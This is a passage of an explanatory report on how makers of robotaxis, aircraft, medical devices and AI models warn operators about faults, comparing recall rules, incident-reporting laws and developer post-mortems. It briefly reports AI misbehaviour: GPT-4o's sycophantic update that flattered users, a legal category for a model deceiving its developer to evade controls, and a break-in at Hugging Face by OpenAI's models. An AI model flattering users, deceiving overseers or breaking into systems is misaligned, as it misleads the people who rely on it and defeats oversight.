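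The files are also a poor basis for ranking companies. They don't include mileage, and a maker whose cars transmit data after every crash will report more crashes than one that relies on customers' phone calls. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 reporting rules for no longer requiring a report when the only consequence of a crash is that a car with Level 2 assistance has to be towed. Crash data on privately owned cars already had large gaps because the maker may never hear of a crash, and this change widens them.

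A more basic limitation is that the order covers only crashes. The order worked in January 2026, when a company's report that a Waymo car had struck a child led NHTSA to open an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). But it doesn't require a report when a robotaxi drives through a line of cones without hitting anyone. NHTSA can still consider such incidents if it learns of them another way.

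### Who operates a car that nobody drives?

The order defines an operator as the entity that runs an automated vehicle on public roads, and NHTSA has clarified that this means organisations, not individuals. Waymo is the maker, owner and operator of most of its fleet, so a finding can reach the legal operator without leaving the company. Several other people can still affect what the car does.

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from cars that are unsure how to proceed. Waymo says they give advice and do not steer. An assistant who knows that the software sometimes misreads a closed lane can look for cones before suggesting a route. In some cities, contractors charge, clean and maintain the cars, and they need to know if a car should stay in the depot until it has an update. Passengers can ask the car to pull over or call for help. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after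 some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video about a Bay Area couple who said their Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police following. A technical notice would have done little for the couple, who needed to know how to stop the car.

A police officer directing traffic at a junction is perhaps the closest thing an autonomous car has to a frontline operator, because the car is supposed to obey her hand signals. Claims Journal reports that one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. If officers had been told about the problem before the update, they could have reduced the risk by staying in the car's line of sight.

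*NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) describes driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA's head called this a "clear pattern" in July 2026, and the agency gave companies until the end of that month to present solutions. The agency addressed its demand to the companies, but fire crews also need to know what a car will do when they wave it away, and that may change with the next software release.

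### What Waymo told people, and when

Waymo's recall reports contain unusually detailed chronologies, though the company wrote them itself.

| Problem | First event in Waymo's account | Action on the cars | Report to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Update, 5–17 November | By 10 December 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Temporary limits in April and May; update, 16–29 June | 12 June 2026 |
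| Flooded high-speed roads | 20 April 2026 | Interim limit the same day | 1 May 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Between 1 October and 6 November 2026 | No freeway driving from mid-November; no final fix by 30 November | 19 November 2026 |

The flood recall shows how quickly a fleet owner can act. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo protected people by barring its cars from such roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, even though it had no final remedy yet.

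The construction-zone recall took longer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on two days in April. Waymo limited freeway driving, then relaxed the limits after taking measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its safety board met on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June, 58 days after the first event. Waymo reported the decision four days later.

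Regulators knew earlier than that. SelfDrivingCars360's *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones* cites Waymo's statement that it notified state and federal agencies about the restrictions. Waymo sent no owner letters because it owned all 3,871 cars, and it correctly told NHTSA that there was "no need for notifications to owners". The recall rules didn't require it to write to highway agencies, construction firms or the police either. NHTSA publishes the recall report, so any of them could have read it, but they would have had to look for it.

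Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. They again entered closed lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November. Rivers recounts that the next day a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. Waymo issued the two safety recalls only after the ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

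In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In November, its cars were still on freeways after eight more events in five weeks. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the later events, and it may have judged them to be different or tried narrower measures first. But the people working in those lanes faced the greatest risk if the company judged wrongly, and they had no formal part in the decision.

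### How Britain names the operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies more directly who is responsible when nobody is driving. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives while the authorisation lasts. If the car travels without anyone who could take over, a separately licensed operator, which may be the same company, must oversee the journey. Both the entity and the operator can face criminal charges for giving the authorities false safety information or failing to provide information they require. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, much as air-accident investigators do.

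The government has been planning to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works. It should make findings less likely to get lost between a developer and a fleet company. But the duty is mainly to inform the authorities, so a British road crew might still depend on them to pass on a warning.

### Does the public need a notice?

A company that owns every car and can restrict all of them within hours has a good argument against warning the public. As with early warnings about medical devices, a general announcement could scare people into a more dangerous choice. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, a passenger who reads about cones and decides to drive herself may be taking a larger risk. Road crews also can't do anything useful with a warning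 while the cars are off the freeway.

But this argument depends on the restriction coming early and the fix working. Waymo's cars went on entering closed lanes after the June update, and NHTSA is now asking whether the school-bus update failed as well. The school district in Austin, Texas, helped to uncover the second problem. On 20 November 2025, three days after Waymo finished installing that update, the district complained that the cars were still passing its buses and asked the company to keep them away from schools during pick-up and drop-off times. The district could spot the violations with the cameras on its buses, but a district without cameras would have needed a recall notice to know what its drivers should look out for.

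Clearer rules on how the cars must behave could also leave makers less room for delay. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is relevant to whether a risk is unreasonable, but weighing it took the board until two weeks after the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. If one of those requirements prohibited entering a closed lane, a maker would have less to debate before it had to report.

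The people who most need a warning are few and easy to identify: highway agencies, police dispatchers, fire services and school districts where the cars operate. They need it when the company first discovers the problem, and again when it lifts a restriction, because the cars are then coming back with a remedy that few people outside the company have tested. On 25 June 2026, Waymo could have sent California's highway agency a message like this:

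> Our cars start using freeways again today. On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. We have changed the software and expect that to prevent a repeat, but please don't rely on cones alone to stop our cars. Where you can, park a work truck across the closed lane ahead of your crew. If one of our cars enters, move clear and call this number, day or night, so we can keep our other cars away from your site.

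## Aircraft and medical devices: notices to professional users

A highway agency could ignore such a message from Waymo, but an airline must act on a safety order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. A mechanic who signs for an inspection she didn't do can lose her licence. Hospitals usually face weaker legal pressure, but many notices about medical devices come with a form that somebody has to sign and return. The readers in both industries are trained, but their training helps only if the maker tells them enough, which the maker of a UPS cargo plane had not done before the plane crashed in November 2025.

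### What an aircraft maker has to report

In the US, section 21.3 of eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* gives companies that hold an FAA design approval, such as the type certificate for an aircraft model, 24 hours to report certain failures to the FAA. The section lists thirteen occurrences, including fires, engine failures and significant fatigue cracks in the main structure. A company must report when it determines that a failure of its product has caused one of these, or that a defect in something it has already released could cause one.

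The 24 hours begin only when the company has made that determination, so they can start much later than the Pentagon's 72 hours, which begin with the first credible information. A company doesn't have to report a failure that it blames on improper maintenance or use. Section 21.3 requires the company to report only to the FAA, not to airlines, although another rule in Part 21 requires it to make changes to maintenance instructions available to the people who must follow them.

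Airlines report separately to the FAA and have 96 hours to do so for certain failures and defects, according to *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, a notice from ARSA, a trade association for repair companies. The FAA collects these reports in one place under its order *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024). An airline can therefore meet its duty to the FAA without the maker hearing about the failure.

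None of the thirteen occurrences clearly describes the harbour drone's failure. The list includes the loss of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, and faults that interfere with control of the aircraft, but the drone's controls worked normally while taking it to the wrong place.

### From service letter to airworthiness directive

Once a maker decides to tell operators about a problem, it has to choose a type of document, but only the FAA can issue documents that bind every operator.

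| Document | Issued by | Typical use | Must operators comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service letter | Maker | Information and product improvements | No |
| Service bulletin | Maker | A recommended inspection, repair or modification | Depends on the type of operation |
| Alert service bulletin | Maker | A potentially critical safety problem | As for a service bulletin, though the maker may ask the FAA for a directive |
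| Airworthiness directive | FAA | An unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design | Yes |
| Emergency airworthiness directive | FAA | A danger too urgent for the usual publication process | Yes, from the moment they receive it |

Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, an operator who hasn't complied with a directive breaks the law on every flight. Makers print "Mandatory" in large red letters on some service bulletins, but private owners can legally ignore even these unless the FAA includes them in a directive, according to FAA's *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (2023). The agency gives the example of a Cessna T337 that ran out of fuel and crashed in 2017, though the pilot and passenger survived. The maker had issued a "mandatory" bulletin calling for regular checks of the fuel gauges, but the aircraft's logbooks contained no evidence of these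 checks.

Makers publish bulletins on their websites, and owners can sign up for emails about their type of aircraft through the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* page. At an airline, mechanics and pilots rarely work from the original document. Engineers at head office assess it and, if they decide to act, write a job card listing what to inspect, with a space for the mechanic's signature. If the change affects how crews fly, the airline amends its flight manual and briefs the pilots. Manuals can omit things that pilots need to know, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX.

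An airline's engineers have to write a job card for a directive, but they can file a service letter if they decide it needs no action. UPS did this twice with letters about the part that later failed.

### What Boeing told UPS about the MD-11

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976 was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine tore away from the wing. The plane crashed into an industrial area, killing three pilots and twelve people on the ground. The aircraft was an MD-11, a model Boeing took over when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

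Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a structure called a pylon. At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches the pylon to the wing. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators found fatigue cracks around the inside of the bearing's outer ring, along a groove designed into it. The ring had split in two, and both lugs had broken.

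Boeing had known for 23 years that the ring could break, but believed that this wasn't dangerous because if one lug then failed, the other would hold the engine. It sent operators a service letter in 2008 and an updated one in 2011. Readers can compare the letters with what Boeing knew by using Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), which reports on an NTSB hearing in May, and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*.

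| Letter | What Boeing had learned | What it told operators |
|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | A broken ring and bent lug in 2002; a broken ring and cracked lug in 2007 | One ring had broken, and existing inspections were sufficient |
| February 2011 | More broken rings, one with a bent lug | Four rings had broken on three aircraft, which would not endanger flight |

Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs. Boeing had redesigned the bearing without the groove, but the 2011 letter still allowed airlines to replace a worn bearing with one of the old design. UPS evaluated each letter and decided to do nothing. Its quality director, Shannon Deckard, told the hearing that knowing about the lug damage would have made the airline more concerned.

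UPS has an obvious interest in saying this, and the letters weren't its only source of information. One of the broken rings was on a UPS aircraft. Boeing had also added a check for displaced rings to the maintenance manual, and ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that UPS didn't require it. The company that maintained the planes says UPS asked its mechanics to look only for corrosion. UPS replies that Boeing never put the new check into the FAA-approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it compulsory. Boeing's letter was somewhat confusing, since it called changes to the inspection "warranted" but also called the existing inspections sufficient.

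The NTSB found ten earlier failures. Airlines and repair firms had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, including only two to both, and had reported one to neither. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, so its witnesses couldn't explain why the company hadn't treated that case as a safety matter. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines make 29,260 flights, instead of 19,900, before the first advanced inspection of the lugs. The FAA agreed, though the aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made only 6,058.

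A stronger document that required the right inspection would probably have prevented the crash. After the accident, UPS checked its 26 remaining MD-11s and found broken rings on three. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and FAA, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had described failures of this bearing ring as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. He was surprised that Boeing didn't do the same in 2011.

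But a maker can't issue an alert for every potential safety issue. An FAA manager told the hearing that Boeing submits about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which about half describe potential safety issues and 50 to 100 lead to directives. That is 2.5–5% of the potential issues. If Boeing sent an alert about all 2,000, airlines would soon struggle to pick out the few that mattered.

Boeing could have added one sentence to the letter it was already sending: "On one aircraft, the broken ring had cracked a lug that holds the engine to the wing." That would have given an airline engineer who disagreed with Boeing's calculation a reason to ask for it. Makers of autonomous systems can likewise describe what they observed as well as how serious they think the problem is, so that operators know what a severity rating is based on and can question it.

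Boeing and the FAA moved quickly after the crash. Boeing recommended on 7 November that all three airlines flying the MD-11 suspend those flights, Air Cargo News reports. The next day the FAA sent an emergency directive to every known US owner and operator. The published version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), grounded the aircraft until they passed an approved inspection and stated that the cause was still under investigation. The agency then extended the order to the older DC-10 and MD-10 because their pylons are similar, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*. The NTSB may not publish its final report on the cause until early 2027.

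### Reports from the cockpit

Pilots and mechanics notice many hazards before the maker does, but may not report them if they made a mistake themselves. In the United States they can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA has no power to fine them or suspend their licences. Its analysts may phone the reporter with questions, then remove names and other identifying details. They alert the FAA or another responsible organisation to urgent hazards, add reports to a public database and publish a monthly newsletter. A pilot misled by a cockpit display can warn crews at other airlines this way without her employer's permission.

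The FAA gives pilots an incentive to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to ASRS within ten days, the agency will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another recent violation.

Nobody checks most of these reports, and their number depends on how willing people are to submit them, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They are more useful for spotting patterns.

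### What reaches civil drones

ASRS accepts reports from drone pilots, but most of aviation's other duties don't apply to small civil drones. Section 21.3 applies to companies with an FAA design approval, and drones that fly under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small unmanned aircraft, generally don't need one. Matternet's M2 delivery drone, which received a type certificate in 2022, is an exception. Airworthiness directives are also designed for certified aircraft, so the owner of an ordinary survey drone is unlikely to receive one.

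Part 107 requires the pilot to tell the FAA within ten days if a crash seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A maker that has declared a drone suitable for flights over people under the FAA's Category 2 or 3 must be ready to notify the public and the FAA of certain defects. If the harbour drone had neither a type certificate nor such a declaration, these rules would not oblige its vendor to tell anyone about the drift. The port would have to get the vendor to agree in the contract to report such faults.

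In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. A buyer planning such flights should check what the current text requires of the maker.

### When a device maker writes to hospitals

Under US law, a hospital may hear about a problem with a medical device before the regulator does. eCFR's *Subpart B—Reports and Records* (21 CFR Part 806) requires the maker to report a correction or removal to the FDA within ten working days of starting it, and the maker may write to its customers before it reports.

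A removal takes a device away from where it is used, while a correction is made without moving it. Corrections include modifying, relabelling or inspecting the device, according to the summary *21 CFR Part 806*, so a software update or a new warning in the instructions can be one. The maker must report a removal or correction if its purpose is to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a legal violation that may present such a risk.

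The report must describe the events that led to the action and any known injuries. It must also list everyone the maker supplied with the device, with addresses and telephone numbers, and include a copy of every message about the correction. The FDA can then see who should have received the warning and how it was worded. Reporting is not an admission that the device harmed anyone. Failing to report can lead to prosecution, as it did for Guidant, which made implanted defibrillators.

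The ten days run from the start of the correction, so Part 806 doesn't require a maker to act on a fault it has only discovered. Separate rules require makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. If a maker decides that an update poses no reportable health issue, it only has to keep a record explaining why. As with Boeing's service letters, much depends on how the company first classifies the problem.

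The FDA sorts recalls into three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death;
- Class II: the harm may be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is unlikely;
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause any harm.

eCFR's *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* defines "risk to health" in the same way as Class I and Class II recalls, so makers generally don't have to report a Class III problem. Hospitals have to decide what to do when the maker's letter arrives, because the FDA may take weeks to assign a class and waiting could leave a dangerous device on the ward.

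In the European Union, except in urgent cases, the maker must report a planned safety correction to the authorities before starting it and send a draft of its field safety notice to the responsible national authority for comment. The notice must be in a language that the member state accepts, explain the malfunction and its risks, and state clearly everything that users need to do. Under these rules, both letters would probably have had to cover the cracked lug, since it was the malfunction's main risk.

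The standard European notice also includes a request to pass it on to everyone in the organisation who needs it. It comes with a reply form on which the hospital confirms that it has received the notice, informed its users and carried out the required actions. British hospitals receive similar notices and forms. For the most serious hazards in England, the health service also issues National Patient Safety Alerts, and each hospital trust must record centrally when it has completed the actions.

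### From the hospital's post to the ward

Suppose a maker finds that a model of infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein at a set rate, can run too fast after a battery change. The maker should send its notice to a named person at the hospital. In England this will often be the medical device safety officer, and in the United States it may be a recall coordinator or risk manager.

The coordinator asks the clinical engineers which pumps are affected. The engineers search the equipment register by model, serial number and software version, and then have to find the pumps, which move between wards with the patients. They may remove some pumps and label the rest. The ward manager explains the problem at each shift handover, so that the night nurse hears it too, and tells the coordinator when everyone on the rota has been briefed. The coordinator should not sign the maker's form until then.

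The label matters because a nurse who misses the briefing still sees it when she picks up the pump. Software that reads scans has no casing to label, and the notice about it might go to the radiology department's IT team while the doctor who relies on its results works in the emergency department. The hospital would need to put the warning on the screen where the results appear.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

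Lee, Patel and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) checked the recall history of 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

These numbers don't measure the failure rate of medical AI. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices includes large scanners in which AI performs one function, and a maker might recall a scanner over a mechanical fault. A count of recalls also misses any algorithm whose errors nobody has noticed. The early recalls still suggest that hospitals should watch a new device especially closely in its first year.

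The study doesn't establish whether clinicians learned how the algorithms had failed, because it relied on FDA records, which typically summarise the reason for a recall in a sentence or two. To find out, researchers would have to read the letters, as Ren and colleagues did for pacemakers and defibrillators. The FDA should have many of them because of Part 806, and can release them after removing trade secrets. Companies might argue that details of an algorithm's errors are trade secrets.

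Doctors need these details partly because a fix can't correct results that the faulty software has already produced. Suppose an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans normally misses 10% of bleeds, but after an update it misses 30% on scans from one model of scanner. If a hospital used the faulty version on 1,000 patients scanned on that model, and 50 of them had a bleed, the tool would have missed about 15 bleeds instead of five. A radiologist may have caught some of these, but someone should look at the scans again. If the notice reads only "We have corrected an issue affecting performance", the hospital can't tell which scans to recheck. The notice should give the scanner model, the type of bleed if known, and the dates when the faulty version was in use.

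### What other industries could copy

Without any change in the law, a drone vendor could address each notice to a named recipient, state the required action and include a reply form. It can also keep a list of every customer, as device makers do, and record a safety contact and a deputy for each site. The European rule that a medical device notice must state every action users need to take would also suit notices about drones.

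The reply form should ask for more than a signature. A vendor writing to the port about calm water could ask:

- Which of your drones have the affected software?
- On what date did you brief the officers on each shift?
- Have you blocked the affected routes in the planning software?
- Have you seen anything similar, even if it caused no damage?

The last question could have helped Boeing, which heard about seven of the ten bearing failures. A vendor would still need to check some of the answers, because a manager can fill in the form without talking to the night shift.

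Other features depend on the law. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type in a day because flying one would then be illegal, but a drone vendor has no such power over its customers. A mechanic takes her signature seriously partly because she could lose her licence over it. ASRS offers pilots protection from penalties, which is of little use to someone who doesn't need a licence to supervise a warehouse robot. That supervisor might still value a confidential channel that her employer can't trace.

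Software can replace some of this legal force. The vendor could program the controller to show the new limit before the next flight and block takeoff until the officer confirms that she has read it. Police and military users would need a way to override the lock, since a drone that won't take off in an emergency could lead to more deaths than one that drifts.

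## AI models: what developers tell customers, users and governments

The developer of an AI model often can't tell who depends on its product, whereas a drone vendor that blocks take-off until the officer has read a warning at least knows which controllers to send the warning to. Suppose the port buys an assistant that reads the tide tables, weather forecast and shipping schedule, then drafts each night's patrol routes. A small software firm sells the assistant, which sends requests over the internet to a model owned by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer knows the firm as a paying customer but may never have heard of the port.

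If the developer learns that its model sometimes leaves things out, the finding has to pass through the software firm and then the port to reach the officer. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States makes anyone responsible for getting it all the way from the developer to the officer.

### What the law requires

Of the instruments below, only Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires anyone to inform the organisations that use the system.

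| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient | Must users or business customers be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements | Immediately | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | Deployers, but not their staff |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A deployer identifies a serious incident | Immediately | The provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | No |
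| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | No |
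| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police if the danger is imminent | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| White House accord | No incident reports among its four practices | None | None | No |

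Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls the electricity supply. If the provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform deployers. The article doesn't specify what the provider must tell them, so a provider could arguably write only that it has "corrected a conformity issue". Article 13 is more helpful because it requires instructions for use that describe foreseeable circumstances in which the system may be dangerous. A buyer could ask for a revised copy of these instructions with every notice.

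Article 26 requires deployers, in turn, to monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. They also have to stop using the system if they think that using it as instructed may be dangerous. If airlines had had a similar duty, Boeing might have learned of the three bearing failures that nobody reported to it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. The provider can send an incomplete report first, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Those measures might include a public warning, but other deployers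 of the same system have no right to one. The European Commission lists detecting risks early and enabling quick action among the article's aims, and other deployers could also act quickly if they were told about incidents.

These duties also start later than many published guides suggest. The original text set a start date of 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

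The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army that buys the harbour drone can't rely on the Act. Civil drones and cars mostly have their own EU safety laws instead. The port's planning assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case Articles 20, 26 and 73 don't apply to it.

The model inside the assistant comes under separate rules, which the amendment didn't postpone. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, quotes Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets specific deadlines: two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five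 for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

The code also requires developers to keep documentation of their models' capabilities and limitations up to date, and they normally have 14 days to answer a software firm that asks for more. The firm behind the port's assistant could ask whether the model has a known tendency to hide missing data, but it would have to think of the question itself.

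In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and it kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

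The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An assistant that sends one drone into a crane would cause far less harm than that. According to the text reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a report on a qualifying incident needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to identify the cause or affected versions, or say what users should do.

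Users can't obtain the report either, because the law exempts it from California's public records act (the law firm Sidley reproduces the text). Legislators and the governor can see reports, but possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025), a news site covering the state's politics. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary of the incidents. An operator might therefore first read about a failure a year after it happened, without learning which model was involved.

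New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law but cuts the reporting deadline from fifteen days to 72 hours. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the report must contain the same four items as California's, the attorney general enforces the Act, and private parties can't sue under it. The shorter deadline will help New York's officials respond to a dangerous theft or loss of control, but like S. 4656, the Senate bill on military AI, it doesn't by itself help the people using the model.

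The most recent and weakest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), which the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, signed on 29 September 2026. It recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

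An auditor may well discover faults that customers should know about, but under the accord those findings would go to the board. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and they could still include a duty to warn customers.

### What developers promise

Each of the three leading developers has a safety framework, a published policy on how it handles the gravest risks from its models. Anthropic promises public risk reports every three to six months in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026). OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework (2025) to publishing test results and the reasons for its decision when it releases a frontier model. Google DeepMind says in its Frontier Safety Framework (2025) that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of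 capability and poses a material risk that the company hasn't reduced.

SB 53 gives these promises some force by requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the promises concern biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, and don't cover failures such as a model losing track of why it started a task.

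Developers describe more ordinary weaknesses in system cards or model cards, the documents they publish with new models. The information can be excellent, but it describes the model at launch. If the developer finds a fault later, customers can't assume that anyone will revise the card or send them the revision.

Developers promise little in their contracts, and their terms of service typically warn that answers may be wrong and leave the customer to check them. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but it makes no comparable promise about a fault in a model that stays in service. European data protection law requires the developer to tell a business customer without undue delay if it leaks personal data that it handles for that customer. That duty would cover a leaked route plan with the officer's name on it, but not a route plan that sends her drone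 into a crane.

Some customers can avoid unexpected changes by choosing a dated version of a model, which the developer promises not to change. This prevents the problem that Bansal and colleagues studied in their sorting game, where an update introduced errors that players didn't expect. A dated version can't prevent faults in the servers that run the model, such as those that caused Anthropic's trouble in 2025.

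### How long explanations took

The best evidence of what developers do in practice comes from the post-mortems they have published voluntarily.

| Failure | First outside complaint | First notice on the developer's own site | Full explanation | Time from complaint to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o, 2025 | 25–27 April | 29 April | 2 May | About a week |
| Three faults in Claude, 2025 | August | Early September | 17 September | Up to six weeks |
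| Three faults in Claude Code, 2026 | Early March | 23 April | 23 April | About seven weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, 2026 | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August | 41 days |

OpenAI was quickest with GPT-4o, which was then the standard model in ChatGPT. On Friday 25 April 2025 it finished installing an update that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first, shorter explanation on 29 April (VentureBeat, 2025).

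The longer post gives an unusually frank account of the cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

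None of this helped people who had already taken the model's advice. A woman whom ChatGPT encouraged on Saturday to quit her job could not have known by Wednesday that the reply came from a faulty version, unless she followed technology news. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, and most of them probably never saw either post. OpenAI doesn't mention contacting anyone whose conversations the update had affected. It could have reached them on the Monday by adding a notice at the top of those conversations.

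The company acknowledged a mistake in communication. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. Of all the developers' commitments, this comes closest to what a frontline operator needs.

Anthropic's faults in 2025 were harder to recognise. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests to the wrong servers. Two more started in late August. One inserted stray characters into answers, and the other sometimes made the model choose a worse next word. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the overlapping symptoms "created a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent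 Claude quality drop* reports that the company also admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Anthropic was better at notifying customers than at detecting the faults. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, listed on 9 September which models two of the faults had affected and between which dates. It added that engineers were still investigating complaints about another model, Claude Opus 4.1. The company reported on 12 September that it had found the causes, and published a technical post-mortem on 17 September. A software firm could use the dates to decide which work to recheck, just as a hospital needs dates to decide which scans to reread.

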